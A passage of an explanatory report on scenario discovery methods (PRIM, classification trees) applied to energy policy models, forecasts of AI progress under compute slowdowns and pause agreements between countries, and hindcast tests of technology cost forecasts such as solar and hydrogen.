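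Coverage and density also depend on the sampled ranges. If licensing varied only between two and five years, the density of the 3.8-year box would fall from 84% to 57% and its coverage from 82% to 64%, even though the rule that makes a reactor late would be the same. Density therefore estimates the probability of failure inside the box only if the runs sample possible futures in proportion to their likelihood. Reweighting the runs can correct their proportions but cannot show what happens outside the sampled ranges.

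### When a renewable energy target costs too much

*Thinking Inside the Box* (2010), by Benjamin Bryant and Robert Lempert, established the method by applying it to a proposal that the United States get 25% of its electricity and motor fuel from renewable sources by 2025. To find the conditions that would make the proposal unacceptably expensive, Bryant and Lempert varied nine inputs and ran the model 882 times. The cost was too high in 89 runs, or 10%.

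EMA Workbench's *Performing Scenario Discovery in Python*, a guide to an open-source package, repeats the search on the original data. The results differ slightly from the published ones because the software does. The guide selects this box:

| Input | Range tested | Range in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Supply of low-cost biomass, million tons | 450 to 1,000 | 450 to 756 |
| "Backstop" price of biomass, per ton | $90 to $200 | $150 to $200 |
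| Price elasticity of transport demand | −0.8 to −0.2 | −0.42 to −0.20 |
| Biofuel production cost, per unit | $67 to $134 | $73 to $134 |

The policy costs too much mainly when cheap biomass is scarce, the backstop (the fallback supply) is expensive, and drivers do not cut back much as fuel prices rise. The box defined by these three conditions contains 87 runs, of which 67 are too expensive (a density of 77%). Those 67 make up 75% of all the runs that are too expensive (the coverage). Applying any one of the conditions alone leaves many affordable runs in the box.

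The limit on biofuel production cost looks doubtful because it excludes only the lowest costs in the range. PRIM can easily produce such a limit by chance, because with nine continuous inputs it compares 18 slices at every step and picks the one that looks best.

Analysts have two standard tests of whether an input belongs among those PRIM limits. In a resampling test, they run PRIM again on random samples of the data and count how often it limits the same inputs. It limited biomass supply, backstop price and demand elasticity in all ten resamples, but it also limited production cost, the doubtful input, in nine. The other test estimates the probability that PRIM would limit an input by chance. That probability was about 16% for production cost and under 0.001% for each of the other three.

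The guide therefore drops the limit on production cost. The box grows to 95 runs, coverage rises to 76% and density falls to 72%. An analyst who relied only on resampling would probably have kept the limit, because a chance pattern in a dataset tends to recur in its resamples. Running the model again with new values and counting the failures in the box is a more convincing test, but it can take a long time with a slow model.

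PRIM then searched for a second box to cover the other 21 expensive runs. The best it found had a density of only 35%, so about a quarter of the failures have no simple description. (EMA Workbench calls this figure coverage, but no whole number of failures out of 21 gives it.)

*Managing Risks of Aggressive Policies to Promote Technology Transitions* (Lempert, 2008) analyzed the same policy using 2,582 runs and treated electricity and motor fuel separately. One box for electricity spending set limits on wind costs and demand elasticity, with a density of 70% and a coverage of 67%. One box for fuel spending set limits on demand elasticity and the cost of converting biomass to fuel, with a density of 83% and a coverage of 84%. The ministry therefore has to choose an output before it looks for the causes of failure, as it does for a ranking.

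Lempert also notes that the model covers only 2025 and leaves out incentives to develop new technology. A renewable energy target might lower the cost of biofuel through research and experience. In the model, the policy has no effect on that cost, so the analysis may overstate how often the policy would fail.

### Classification trees

The main alternative to PRIM is the classification tree. The usual algorithm, CART (classification and regression trees), splits all the runs into two groups at a single value of one input, then splits each group again. It chooses each split to make the groups as pure as possible. The usual measure is Gini impurity:

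impurity = 1 − (share of failures)² − (share of successes)²

The eight reactor runs have an impurity of 1 − 0.75² − 0.25² = 0.375. Splitting them by learning rate gives one group with only failures, whose impurity is 0, and one with two failures and two successes, whose impurity is 0.5. The average is 0.25. Splitting by funding also gives 0.25, while splitting by delay leaves the average at 0.375. CART could therefore split by learning rate first and then split the 20% group by funding, giving three groups that each contain only failures or only successes.

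CART produced eight boxes on Bryant and Lempert's data. The best box had a coverage of 61% and a density of 64%, both lower than for the PRIM box. Adding the next best box raised coverage to 83% but lowered density to 57%.

Because a tree divides up all the runs, it also shows where the policy is safe. Three of the eight boxes have no failures, and together they contain 618 runs, 70% of the total. Transport demand had an elasticity stronger than −0.44 in 528 runs, and only one of those was too expensive. A government worried about the cost of the target might find this description of the safe conditions more useful than the description of the failures.

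Trees have weaknesses too. CART makes each split without considering later ones, and it often cuts a single region into several boxes. *Exploratory Modeling & Scenario Discovery*, from the CEVE 421/521 lecture notes, warns that trees can fit chance patterns and have unstable splits. PRIM also gives the analyst a sequence of boxes to choose from, while CART gives one result for each choice of settings.

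### Slanted boundaries

Both PRIM and CART have trouble when failure depends on a sum or a ratio. In the late-reactor example, the boundary is the diagonal line where development and licensing times add up to ten years. The best box that contains no successes covers only half of the failures, and more runs would not raise that share.

The simplest remedy is to add the total time as an input. A single limit, "more than ten years in total", then has 100% coverage and 100% density. This works because the sum of the two times is meaningful and the analyst knew to try it.

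PCA-PRIM, a variant of PRIM, searches for useful combinations automatically by rotating the inputs before it starts peeling. The resulting rule may be hard to explain. In an illustration by ter Horst and colleagues, 0.6 times GDP growth, minus 0.4 times the fuel price, plus 1.2 times investment risk must be at most 2.5. Few ministers could tell whether their country met this condition. Logistic regression, an alternative, estimates a probability of failure for each combination of inputs, but in its usual form it assumes that the boundary between success and failure is straight.

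ter Horst and colleagues tested whether a tree with slanted cuts would do better. They compared PRIM and CART with HHCART(D), a version of CART that can combine several inputs in one split. Instead of a policy model, they used shapes whose true boundaries they knew. They designed eight shapes and used two of them for this comparison, a rectangle turned by 45 degrees and a barbell, each with two inputs and 10,000 points. They also blurred the edges by relabelling some points just outside each shape, since real models rarely have a sharp line between success and failure. Even the exact outline of a shape would therefore miss some of the points of interest.

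| Shape | Algorithm | Coverage | Density | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | PRIM | 79% | 80% | 1 |
| | CART | 70% | 86% | 3 |
| | HHCART(D) | 80% | 84% | 2 |
| Barbell | PRIM | 68% | 93% | 2 |
| | CART | 77% | 90% | 4 |
| | HHCART(D) | 88% | 79% | 1 |

HHCART(D) described the barbell as a single region but needed four slanted limits. With more splits, it reached 83% on both measures but required three regions and seven slanted limits. Ter Horst and colleagues conclude that PRIM is still the best choice for scenario discovery.

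That conclusion depends heavily on how much one values simplicity. On the rectangle, HHCART(D) had slightly better coverage and density than PRIM, so PRIM is preferable only because its single box is easier to explain. The analysts also chose PRIM's boxes by hand, and a less experienced user might choose worse ones. With two inputs, anyone can see on a chart whether a box fits, but the comparison did not test the three algorithms on a model with thirty inputs, where that check is impossible. Still, it gives no reason to prefer slanted cuts, which were supposed to be good at these shapes.

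### A search through 5,760 energy futures

Wessel, Iyer and colleagues, in *Large Ensemble Exploration of Global Energy Transitions Under National Emissions Pledges*, applied a looser form of scenario discovery to GCAM, the world energy model in which nuclear cost had ranked first. They varied eleven inputs:

- whether countries keep their emissions pledges
- how strongly policy rewards storing carbon in forests and other land
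- population and income
- investment risk
- the cost of wind and solar power
- the cost of capturing carbon dioxide from the air
- the spread of hydrogen
- energy efficiency in industry
- energy efficiency in buildings
- the electrification of transport
- the effect of climate change on heating and cooling

Population and income had five settings, wind and solar costs had three, and the rest had two. The team ran every combination, except that the land policy varied only when countries kept their pledges. That makes 1,920 runs without the pledges and 3,840 with them.

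The emissions pledges did most to separate high from low electricity prices in 2050, followed by investment risk, the cost of wind and solar, and population and income. Prices were highest when four conditions held together:

1. Countries keep their pledges.
2. Investors charge more to finance clean energy in countries with weak institutions, and more for riskier technologies.
3. Wind and solar power stay expensive.
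4. Population is low and income is high.

When investment risk was equal everywhere and wind and solar costs were low or medium, the average price was below the average across all runs, even when countries kept their pledges. A government that wants to meet its pledge without high prices therefore has a reason to make clean energy less risky to finance.

This result has no coverage or density because Wessel and colleagues did not label any run as a failure. They fitted a random forest, which averages the predictions of many trees, to the full range of prices. This avoids an arbitrary threshold but leaves out information that a PRIM analysis would give. The four conditions select 256 of the 5,760 runs, and the analysis does not show how many of the other runs had equally high prices. The number of runs also does not indicate probability, since two-thirds of the 5,760 include the pledges only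 because the land policy doubled that half of the design.

Very different conditions can lead to the same result. *Scenario Discovery Analysis of Drivers of Solar and Wind Energy Transitions* (Woodard, Snyder and colleagues, 2023) found four main paths to a high share of wind and solar power in nearly 4,000 GCAM runs. *Representing Socio-Economic Uncertainty in Human System Models* (Morris, Reilly and colleagues, 2021) compared runs with almost the same American economic growth and the same climate target. In one high-growth run, gas power in 2050 was at about its median level, while in another it was near its 90th percentile. A single box would describe such results badly because it would either miss some of the paths or include much of the space between them.

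Finding several paths to failure takes many model runs, since each path contains only some of the cases. An emulator can approximate these runs with much less computing time. *Emulating the Global Change Analysis Model* (2024) describes one for GCAM that uses the same 12 inputs as Woodard and colleagues. Small errors in the emulator matter most near the threshold between success and failure, where they can change how a case is classified. An analyst can check for such errors by running the full model on a sample of points near the edges of each box.

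In the worst failures, the model may produce no result, as with the three combinations in the UK study that could not meet the carbon budget. Wessel and colleagues tried removing carbon capture and direct air capture from GCAM entirely, but most of the runs with pledges then had no solution, so they made direct air capture expensive instead. PRIM needs only a label for each run, so an analyst can label a run a failure if the model finds no way to meet the target. The analyst should first check that the target cannot be met, since a model can also stop because of a numerical error.

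## Investment and restraint in forecasts of AI progress

In most of the energy models, investment adds capacity, and cost falls as capacity grows. Forecasters of AI progress mostly model instead how spending increases computing power and how researchers improve the algorithms that use it. They often forecast the length of task that an AI model can complete.

AI companies use computing power to train new models, to run experiments on better training methods, and to run finished models for customers. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result. Forecasters combine computing power and algorithmic efficiency into one measure called "effective compute". If algorithms become twice as efficient, each unit of computing power counts as two.

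METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of a software task by how long it takes human professionals. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes in half of its attempts. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. A scenario analysis might set its success threshold at a horizon of one month by 2030. Like a technology readiness level (TRL), a time horizon does not indicate a model's price or how many people use it.

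### If computing power grows more slowly

AI companies may not be able to keep multiplying their spending on computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, calculated what slower growth would do to time horizons. Their model has two equations:

Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, A is the efficiency of algorithms, C is the computing power used for training and E is the computing power used for experiments. The first equation makes the time horizon depend only on effective compute. In the second, algorithms improve faster when companies run more experiments, and β and λ are positive. A larger β means that improvements get harder to find more quickly. The main result takes three steps:

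1. The growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. It is steady only when A^β grows as fast as E^λ, so it settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E.
2. The growth rate of Y is γ times the combined growth rates of C and A, where γ is the percentage rise in the time horizon when effective compute rises by 1%.
3. If C and E both grow at rate g, the time horizon grows at γ × (1 + λ/β) × g.

Time horizons and computing power both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025, which implies that γ was constant too. If γ stays constant, halving the growth rate of computing power halves the growth rate of time horizons.

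Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, if computing power quadruples every year, the time horizon doubles about every seven months, which matches METR's trend. If computing power only doubles every year, the time horizon doubles about every 14 months.

To test whether γ is constant, the team used two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family use nearly the same algorithms and differ only in computing power. If γ is constant, plotting time horizon against computing power on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for both families. A single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in 30 data points, and 95% after a correction for models trained on too much or too little data for their size.

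The team estimated most of these time horizons from other benchmarks instead of measuring them directly. The test also covers only the first equation, because it holds algorithms fixed. The same data imply that algorithms became about 3.5 times as efficient each year, but the 95% confidence interval is about 2 to 37 times.

Whitfill and colleagues based their forecast on press reports of OpenAI's projected spending on computing power to 2030. Under these projections, computing power grows at about the old rate until 2028, and then its growth slows. This delays a one-month time horizon from 2029 to 2033. If the model has to succeed 80% of the time instead of 50%, the delay is seven years.

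Harder targets are delayed more because more of the progress towards them happens after the slowdown. Suppose the time horizon is 65 hours at the start of 2028, and from then on it doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. A working month of 167 hours then arrives about nine months late, while a working year of 2,000 hours arrives almost three years late. (OpenAI's projections imply a much sharper slowdown than this.)

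The data also fit a curve in which γ falls as computing power grows, so that each increase helps less than the one before. With that curve, a one-week time horizon arrives seven years late instead of two years late.

Measurements made since then cannot test the projected delays, because the slowdown does not start until about 2028. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that METR estimated a time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. This was above the long-run trend. If the time horizon doubled every seven months from there, it would reach about 17 hours by December 2026. The best models now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so there is no sign of a slowdown yet.

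If the growth of time horizons is speeding up while the growth of computing power is not, something other than computing power is accelerating progress. The causes cannot be separated using data up to 2025 because they all rose together, as research and experience did while the cost of wind turbines changed. A model in which the time horizon grows with calendar time would fit the trend equally well and predict no delay.

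### If AI does the research

The most contested assumption is that algorithmic progress depends only on computing power for experiments, not on the number of researchers. Some algorithms support this view. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a memory-saving technique that helps little in small models and much more in large ones. Its value would be hard to see without large experiments. But layer normalization, which makes training faster, helps at every size, so a company could discover it with little computing power.

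Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which algorithmic progress depends on both experiments and human researchers, with a weight of 0.67 on researchers. With staff growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of computing power reduces the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%. Assuming that computing power had been quadrupling every year, the reduction would be about 38% even if experiments needed no computing power, because training would still need it.

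The forecast is much less secure if AI systems do the research. Suppose their research effort is proportional to algorithmic efficiency times the computing power they run on. Better algorithms then increase research effort, which improves the algorithms further. In the version with researchers, progress accelerates even with a fixed stock of computing power if the weight on researchers times λ/β is more than 1. People in the field call this a software-only singularity. The values above give 0.67 × 0.95 = 0.64, which is below the threshold, but both are rough estimates. Above the threshold, slower growth in computing power might delay progress only briefly.

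### A model of investment and automation

The slowdown model treats spending on computing power as an input, but that spending also depends on how useful AI turns out to be. *GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea and colleagues, 2025) presents an integrated assessment model that includes this feedback. In the model, investment buys computing power and research, the resulting AI systems automate tasks, and the economy produces more, which pays for further investment.

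Two inputs control how training translates into automation. The first is the effective compute needed to train a system that can do every task, which defaults to 10^36.5 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and ranges from 10^33 to 10^41. The largest training run at the start of 2025 used about 5 × 10^25. The second input, the "FLOP gap", sets how much of the distance from that run to the full requirement lies between the first newly automated tasks and the last. It defaults to 55% and ranges from 40% to 80%. Within the gap, each tenfold increase in training compute automates the same additional share of tasks.

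Erdil and colleagues write that the FLOP gap is the main control on the speed of automation. A rough calculation shows how its effect compares with that of the training requirement. It assumes that the largest training run grows tenfold a year in effective compute, and it leaves out the feedback from automation to investment:

| Input changed | Years from 2025 until AI can do half of all tasks | Years from the first new automation to full automation |
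|---|---|---|
| None (defaults) | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| Training requirement of 10^33 | 5.1 | 4.0 |
| Training requirement of 10^41 | 10.6 | 8.4 |
| FLOP gap of 40% | 8.4 | 4.3 |
| FLOP gap of 80% | 6.0 | 8.6 |

As with the reactor, which input matters more depends on the output being measured. The training requirement changes the halfway date by 5.5 years and the FLOP gap by only 2.4, but the two have almost the same effect on how long the transition lasts.

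The training requirement comes largely from comparisons with the human brain and evolution, so it is a weak basis for predicting a date. Other inputs include the returns to research on hardware and software, and how steeply costs rise when companies expand computing power quickly. The default assumption is that companies need about two years to expand it without severe extra cost.

Users can add a tax on hardware or a cap on the largest training run. With a 25% tax, the same budget buys 20% less computing power. This reduces automation, which in turn leaves less output to reinvest.

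The effect of a cap is harder to predict. If the limit is 10^32 effective operations, the defaults imply that training alone can automate about 32% of tasks. But a model can also do harder tasks if it runs for longer on each one. Under the defaults, the extra running time can help as much as making the training run about 300 times larger, which would raise the share to about 70%. Companies would pay for that time only on tasks valuable enough to justify it.

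A real cap would probably count physical operations, not effective ones. In GATE, algorithms initially double in efficiency about once a year, so the largest permitted run would at first become about twice as powerful each year. Companies could also shift work outside the capped run. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* points out that existing measures of computing power miss knowledge distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one, and the generation of synthetic training data. Modeling the cap as a fixed ceiling on capability would therefore overstate its effect.

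GATE also has a single planner who invests for the good of society, so it cannot show how rival companies would respond to a tax or a cap. An optional setting makes the planner undervalue research (by default, by a factor of eight), which brings investment closer to what private companies would choose. The model does not include AI that automates research, so it leaves out the feedback that could lead to a software-only singularity.

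### How long an agreement to pause could last

A government may hesitate to restrain its own AI companies if a rival country would overtake them. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models an agreement in which two countries both stop making their AI systems more capable. One country is six months ahead of the other, and each can pay to check on the other.

In Gan's example, the follower would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped. This is longer than its six-month lag because much of its progress comes from copying the leader, and there is less to copy as the gap closes. During the pause, both countries keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. The later in the pause the follower starts cheating, therefore, the less time it can take to catch up, and the less time the leader has to detect the cheating and respond.

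The amount of monitoring needed follows from the payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats without being caught in time, and 1.0 if both race. A cheat who is caught in time ends up in the race. Cheating stops paying when the chance of being caught in time, p, satisfies

p × 1.0 + (1 − p) × 3.2 ≤ 2.5

so p must be at least 32%. If monitoring would detect cheating at an average rate of m times a month, the chance of detection within w months is 1 − e^(−mw), and m must be at least 0.383/w. Monitoring costs each country 27m. An agreement is worth at most 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for a rate above 0.056.

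| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Detection rate needed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 |

The required monitoring rate passes 0.056 at month 18.9, after which monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Even before then, 68% of attempts to cheat would succeed at the minimum monitoring rate, which only makes cheating unprofitable on average.

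Gan describes the numbers as an illustrative scenario, not estimates of what either country can do. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed the growth of computing power, and chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring without evidence to calibrate them. The model attributes 81% of the follower's early progress to copying, a figure that comes from fitting it to the assumed lag and catch-up time.

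The agreement's projected end date is unreliable because changing a single input can shift it substantially. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If computing power doubles every three months, the agreement lasts only until month 10.9. A follower that has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, too fast for any agreement at the original monitoring cost.

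The payoffs are also based on lower risks of catastrophe than those in the scenario. With the scenario's risks, a race is at first so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than restart in response to cheating, so its threat to restart is not credible. Safety research during the pause makes a race less dangerous, so the agreement becomes possible at month 6.1, but it stops being possible at month 10.4.

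Gan also counts being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In the main example, a leader that waited out a full 36-month pause would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human experts in every field. If building that AI first were all that mattered, the follower would gain little by cheating.

As long as the follower's computing power keeps growing, a pause in AI research alone leaves less and less time to respond. An agreement that also froze the follower's computing power would keep that time from shrinking. This gives negotiators a reason to discuss limits on chips as well as on research, whether or not they accept the 18.9-month figure.

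### Inputs from late 2026

Capital spending is the easiest of the recent developments to put into a model. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026) reports 2026 plans of about $220 billion at Amazon, up to $205 billion at Alphabet, about $170 billion at Microsoft and up to $145 billion at Meta. These total up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. GATE's default starting value is $200 billion a year for the whole industry, with a range of $50 billion to $800 billion, so an analyst should update the default.

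If hardware gives 27.5% more computing power per dollar each year, the starting rate in GATE, the higher spending would buy about 2.3 times as much new computing power as in 2025. This is an upper estimate, because the companies may spend less than planned and some of the money will go to other things. Announced plans for later years deserve the same caution as announced hydrogen projects.

American voters opposed data centres in nearly all of 41 local ballot measures on 3 November 2026, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). A model can represent the votes as longer construction times, for example by raising GATE's two-year expansion time towards its upper limit of four years. The size of the increase is hard to estimate because the votes may have almost no effect on national computing power if companies build in the next county,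 but could delay many projects at once if opposition spreads.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is harder to represent. AI companies signed this set of voluntary commitments with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The administration calls all AI "super intelligence". Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December. None of the three models has an input for audits. An analyst could add a delay before each release and a chance that companies ignore the commitments, but there is no record yet from which to estimate either. Gan's model also requires each country to monitor the other, which the accord does not provide for.

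### Planning for short and long timelines

Sarma and colleagues reviewed forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Language models drafted most of the review, and the team checked and revised it. Changing the definition alone can move a forecast by decades. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

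Forecasts based on computing power have other weaknesses. They usually come from a single team, and nobody has systematically replicated the most influential ones or tested them under other assumptions. Small changes to the assumed efficiency of the brain can shift the predicted dates by decades. Benchmarks of AI progress also quickly stop being useful, as models reach the top scores or train on the test questions. The review recommends independent tests of the models, including transparent sensitivity analyses.

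Nobody can check a forecast of AGI before AGI arrives, but some related forecasts can be checked sooner. The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize. In a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts put the chance that AI would solve one of them by 2040 at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven, was proved with the help of AI. One such result isn't enough to show whose forecasts are generally better, but it counts against the more sceptical group.

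Sarma and colleagues recommend policies that would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. These include technical expertise in government, the capacity to test AI systems, tracking of AI progress, safety research and forums for international coordination. The usefulness of other policies depends on when AGI arrives. Strict near-term safety requirements make more sense if AGI is close, while waiting to see how AI affects jobs makes more sense if it is far off.

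They also recommend tying each kind of policy to different evidence. Security measures should be based on what AI systems can do, even before companies release them. Governments can base help for workers on observed effects on jobs, but they need to set up the programmes years earlier. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

The review argues for these policies but does not calculate how each would perform across a set of modelled futures. It also assumes that AI investment and progress continue, and does not develop a scenario of long stagnation, in which some of the spending might be wasted. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations would come too late if AGI arrives within a few years, so they advise starting immediately with whatever a government can do fastest.

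## Testing the models against what happened

Most results of a scenario analysis are conditional, which makes them hard to test against what happened. Suppose an analyst tells a ministry that a larger budget would make a reactor 20% cheaper in 2045 than it would otherwise be. Testing this claim would require knowing the reactor's cost under both budgets, but only one of them can be observed. And when a result looks wrong, the modeller can usually point to an assumption that did not come true.

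Analysts can still test parts of a claim about how investment or regulation affects a technology. If a model predicts cost from production, they can later replace the assumed production with the real figures and check the predicted cost against the actual one. They can also check how often a method's ranges contain the outcome. If it produces 100 ranges, each with a stated 90% probability of containing the outcome, about 90 should do so. Past policy changes that affected some companies or countries more than others give a rough idea of what would have happened without the change, as in Frank and Graham's comparison of drug companies. Only this last kind of test directly addresses the effect of investment or regulation, and a new technology may offer no such case.

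### Hindcasts of 62 technologies

Hindcasting saves the wait for new data, because analysts forecast from a past year, using only earlier data, and compare the result with what followed. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, did this for 62 technologies, including beer, aluminium, transistors and solar power. Each had 10 to 39 years of unbroken data on cost and production. The team compared six rules:

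| Rule | What unit cost depends on |
|---|---|
| Moore | Time |
| Wright | Cumulative production |
| Lagged Wright | Cumulative production up to the previous year |
| Goddard | Annual production |
| Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen | Annual production and earlier cumulative production |
| Nordhaus | Time and cumulative production |

The Nordhaus rule fitted past data well but made large and erratic errors on later data, so the team dropped it. This is overfitting, and it shows why a good fit to the past is weak evidence for a model. The other five rules produced 37,745 errors, which grew with the number of years ahead, h, roughly as follows:

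√|log₁₀(actual cost ÷ forecast cost)| = a + b × h

Across the five rules, a was between 0.16 and 0.19 and b between 0.024 and 0.028. The middle of those ranges gives these typical errors:

| Years ahead | Forecast too high or too low by a factor of |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.5 |
| 20 | 3.0 |

Wright's law produced the most accurate forecasts, and Moore's law was almost as accurate. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between rules, so the technology is a better guide to the likely error than the choice of rule.

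The two laws perform alike because production has usually grown exponentially. If cumulative production grows at rate g and cost falls at rate m, cost also follows Wright's law with an exponent of −m/g, and the data fit both laws equally well. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), a later set of hindcasts, found that when one law's cost forecast is too high, the other's usually is too, by a similar amount.

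The difference between the two laws still matters to a government considering a subsidy, because raising production reduces cost only under Wright's law. Nagy and colleagues note that their database has too few cases where production departed from exponential growth to tell the laws apart. Their hindcasts are therefore good evidence that costs can be forecast, but they give almost no support to the claim that subsidies reduce costs.

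Hindcasting also needs historical data, which a new reactor design does not have. A product that failed within a few years could not enter the database, which probably makes progress look more regular than it is. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* applies hindcasting to the spread of eight technologies in 39 countries, with up to 72 projections for each technology and country. It includes only technologies that had enough data to test.

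### How wide the ranges should be

A forecast range should reflect how erratic the technology's past has been and how long a record there is. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a trend, derived how large the forecast errors should be, and checked the result on 53 technologies. In the simplest version, where each year's shock is independent of the last, the variance of the error after h years is

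σ² × (h + h²/m)

Here σ is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term in the brackets comes from new shocks, and the second from misjudging the trend, an error that accumulates every year. With shocks of 10% and ten years of data, a ten-year forecast is typically wrong by a factor of about 1.6, which falls to about 1.4 with thirty years of data.

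Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, applied this approach to Wright's law. They rely on earlier tests with roughly 6,000 forecasts for 50 technologies, in which the errors closely matched the predicted sizes up to 20 years ahead. (The tests are less independent than that number suggests, because forecasts from 2000 and 2001 for the same technology share most of their data.)

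Way and colleagues then made hindcasts for solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers. They gave the model each technology's actual deployment after the forecast date, which is how to score a cost forecast that assumed a different level of deployment. Most later costs of solar, wind and batteries fell within the 95% ranges. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate, and their ranges were wide because the record is short and volatile. These hindcasts test only the link from deployment to cost, whereas a forecaster in 2010 would also have had to guess the deployment.

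### Experts against data

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested expert elicitation in the same way. They compared earlier forecasts of 2019 costs for six energy technologies, including solar and wind power, with the costs observed that year. Some of the forecasts came from experts, and others were based on data and used either Wright's or Moore's law.

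The observed costs fell within the data-based ranges much more often than within the experts' ranges. The data-based medians were also closer to the observed costs for five of the six technologies, according to CORDIS's *How reliable are forecasts of future energy technology costs?* The ranges covered the 5th to the 95th percentile, so a well-calibrated method should have missed about one outcome in ten.

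Both approaches underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues attribute this to changes across the whole energy sector, driven by policy, markets and society. If so, the six results are closer to one test than to six, because the same changes affected them all. The researchers caution, in CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, that they studied one period and a group of related technologies. An analyst who samples each technology's cost independently would miss these shared errors and make the cost range for the whole energy system too narrow.

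The experts' ranges were too narrow even for well-known technologies. A technical brief from Berkeley Lab compares a 2015 survey on wind power with costs in 2019 and 2020, which were lower than even the estimates the experts had given a 10% chance. Over those five years, onshore wind's learning rate was 35% to 46%, two to four times its long-run value, so a curve fitted to older data would also have missed much of the fall.

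Experts may do better with questions about engineering. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method by Sievert and colleagues in which experts rate how complex a component is and how much it has to be customised for each site. The analyst then looks up the learning rates of components with similar ratings. In tests on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, the projected ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. Three technologies are a small sample, and wide ranges overlap more easily, but the method could at least be used for a reactor that nobody has built.

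### Too pessimistic about solar, too optimistic about nuclear

The best-documented failure concerns solar power. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections by nine modelling teams of how fast the investment cost of solar systems would fall between 2010 and 2020. The projections averaged 2.6% a year, and all were below 6%, but the cost actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade, the average projected rate would have cut the cost by 23%, while the actual rate cut it by 80%. A forecast made in 2010 with Wright's law came much closer to the 2020 cost.

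Some of the error probably came from underestimating deployment. At a learning rate of 20%, cost falls by 4.4% a year if cumulative production grows by 15% a year, and by 11% if it grows by 44%, solar's average growth over thirty years. A modeller with the right learning rate could still have been far too pessimistic about cost. In most of these models, deployment is itself a result that depends on the modelled cost and on limits the modellers set, so blaming the deployment figures is a weak defence of the models.

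One such limit is a floor cost, below which a technology's modelled cost cannot fall. Way and colleagues found that solar costs had repeatedly fallen below the floors in these models, and they know of no evidence for having floors. In the eight-run reactor example, a floor of 50 would raise the two lowest costs, 44.8 and 26.2, to 50 and halve the variance. The analysis would look more certain because the modeller had ruled out costs below 50.

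*Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (Energy Transitions Commission, 2026) reports that yearly solar installations have again far exceeded forecasts, and that batteries and electric vehicles are also ahead of expectations. *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement* (Baumgärtner, 2025) examined recent forecasts of where solar and wind growth will level off and found many of them statistically unreliable.

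Correcting every forecast in the optimistic direction would be a mistake. Trancik and colleagues point out that forecasters have overestimated the progress of nuclear power and of bioenergy with carbon capture. According to Way and colleagues, carbon capture has been used commercially in oil production for fifty years, and its cost has not fallen at all in that time. Ives, Righetti and colleagues (2021) note in *A new perspective on decarbonising the global energy system* that the average cost of nuclear electricity has risen over the past half-century, partly in response to safety concerns.

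One plausible explanation is that factories make solar panels and batteries by the million, while each nuclear or carbon capture plant is a large construction project with its own design problems. The data-based forecasts for 2030 by Meng and colleagues follow this pattern. They are lower than the experts' forecasts for the more modular technologies and higher for the less modular ones. The eight-run example for the ministry's reactor used learning rates of 10% and 20%, but the history of nuclear power suggests that the range should include zero and negative rates.

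### What happened to the hydrogen projects

Company announcements have also been far too optimistic. Odenweller and Ueckerdt (2025), in *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, followed 190 green hydrogen projects that companies had planned to open in 2023:

| Date of the count | Capacity planned for 2023, or operating |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 4.3 gigawatts planned |
| 2022 | 2.6 gigawatts planned |
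| 2023 | 1.0 gigawatt planned |
| 2024 | 0.3 gigawatts operating |

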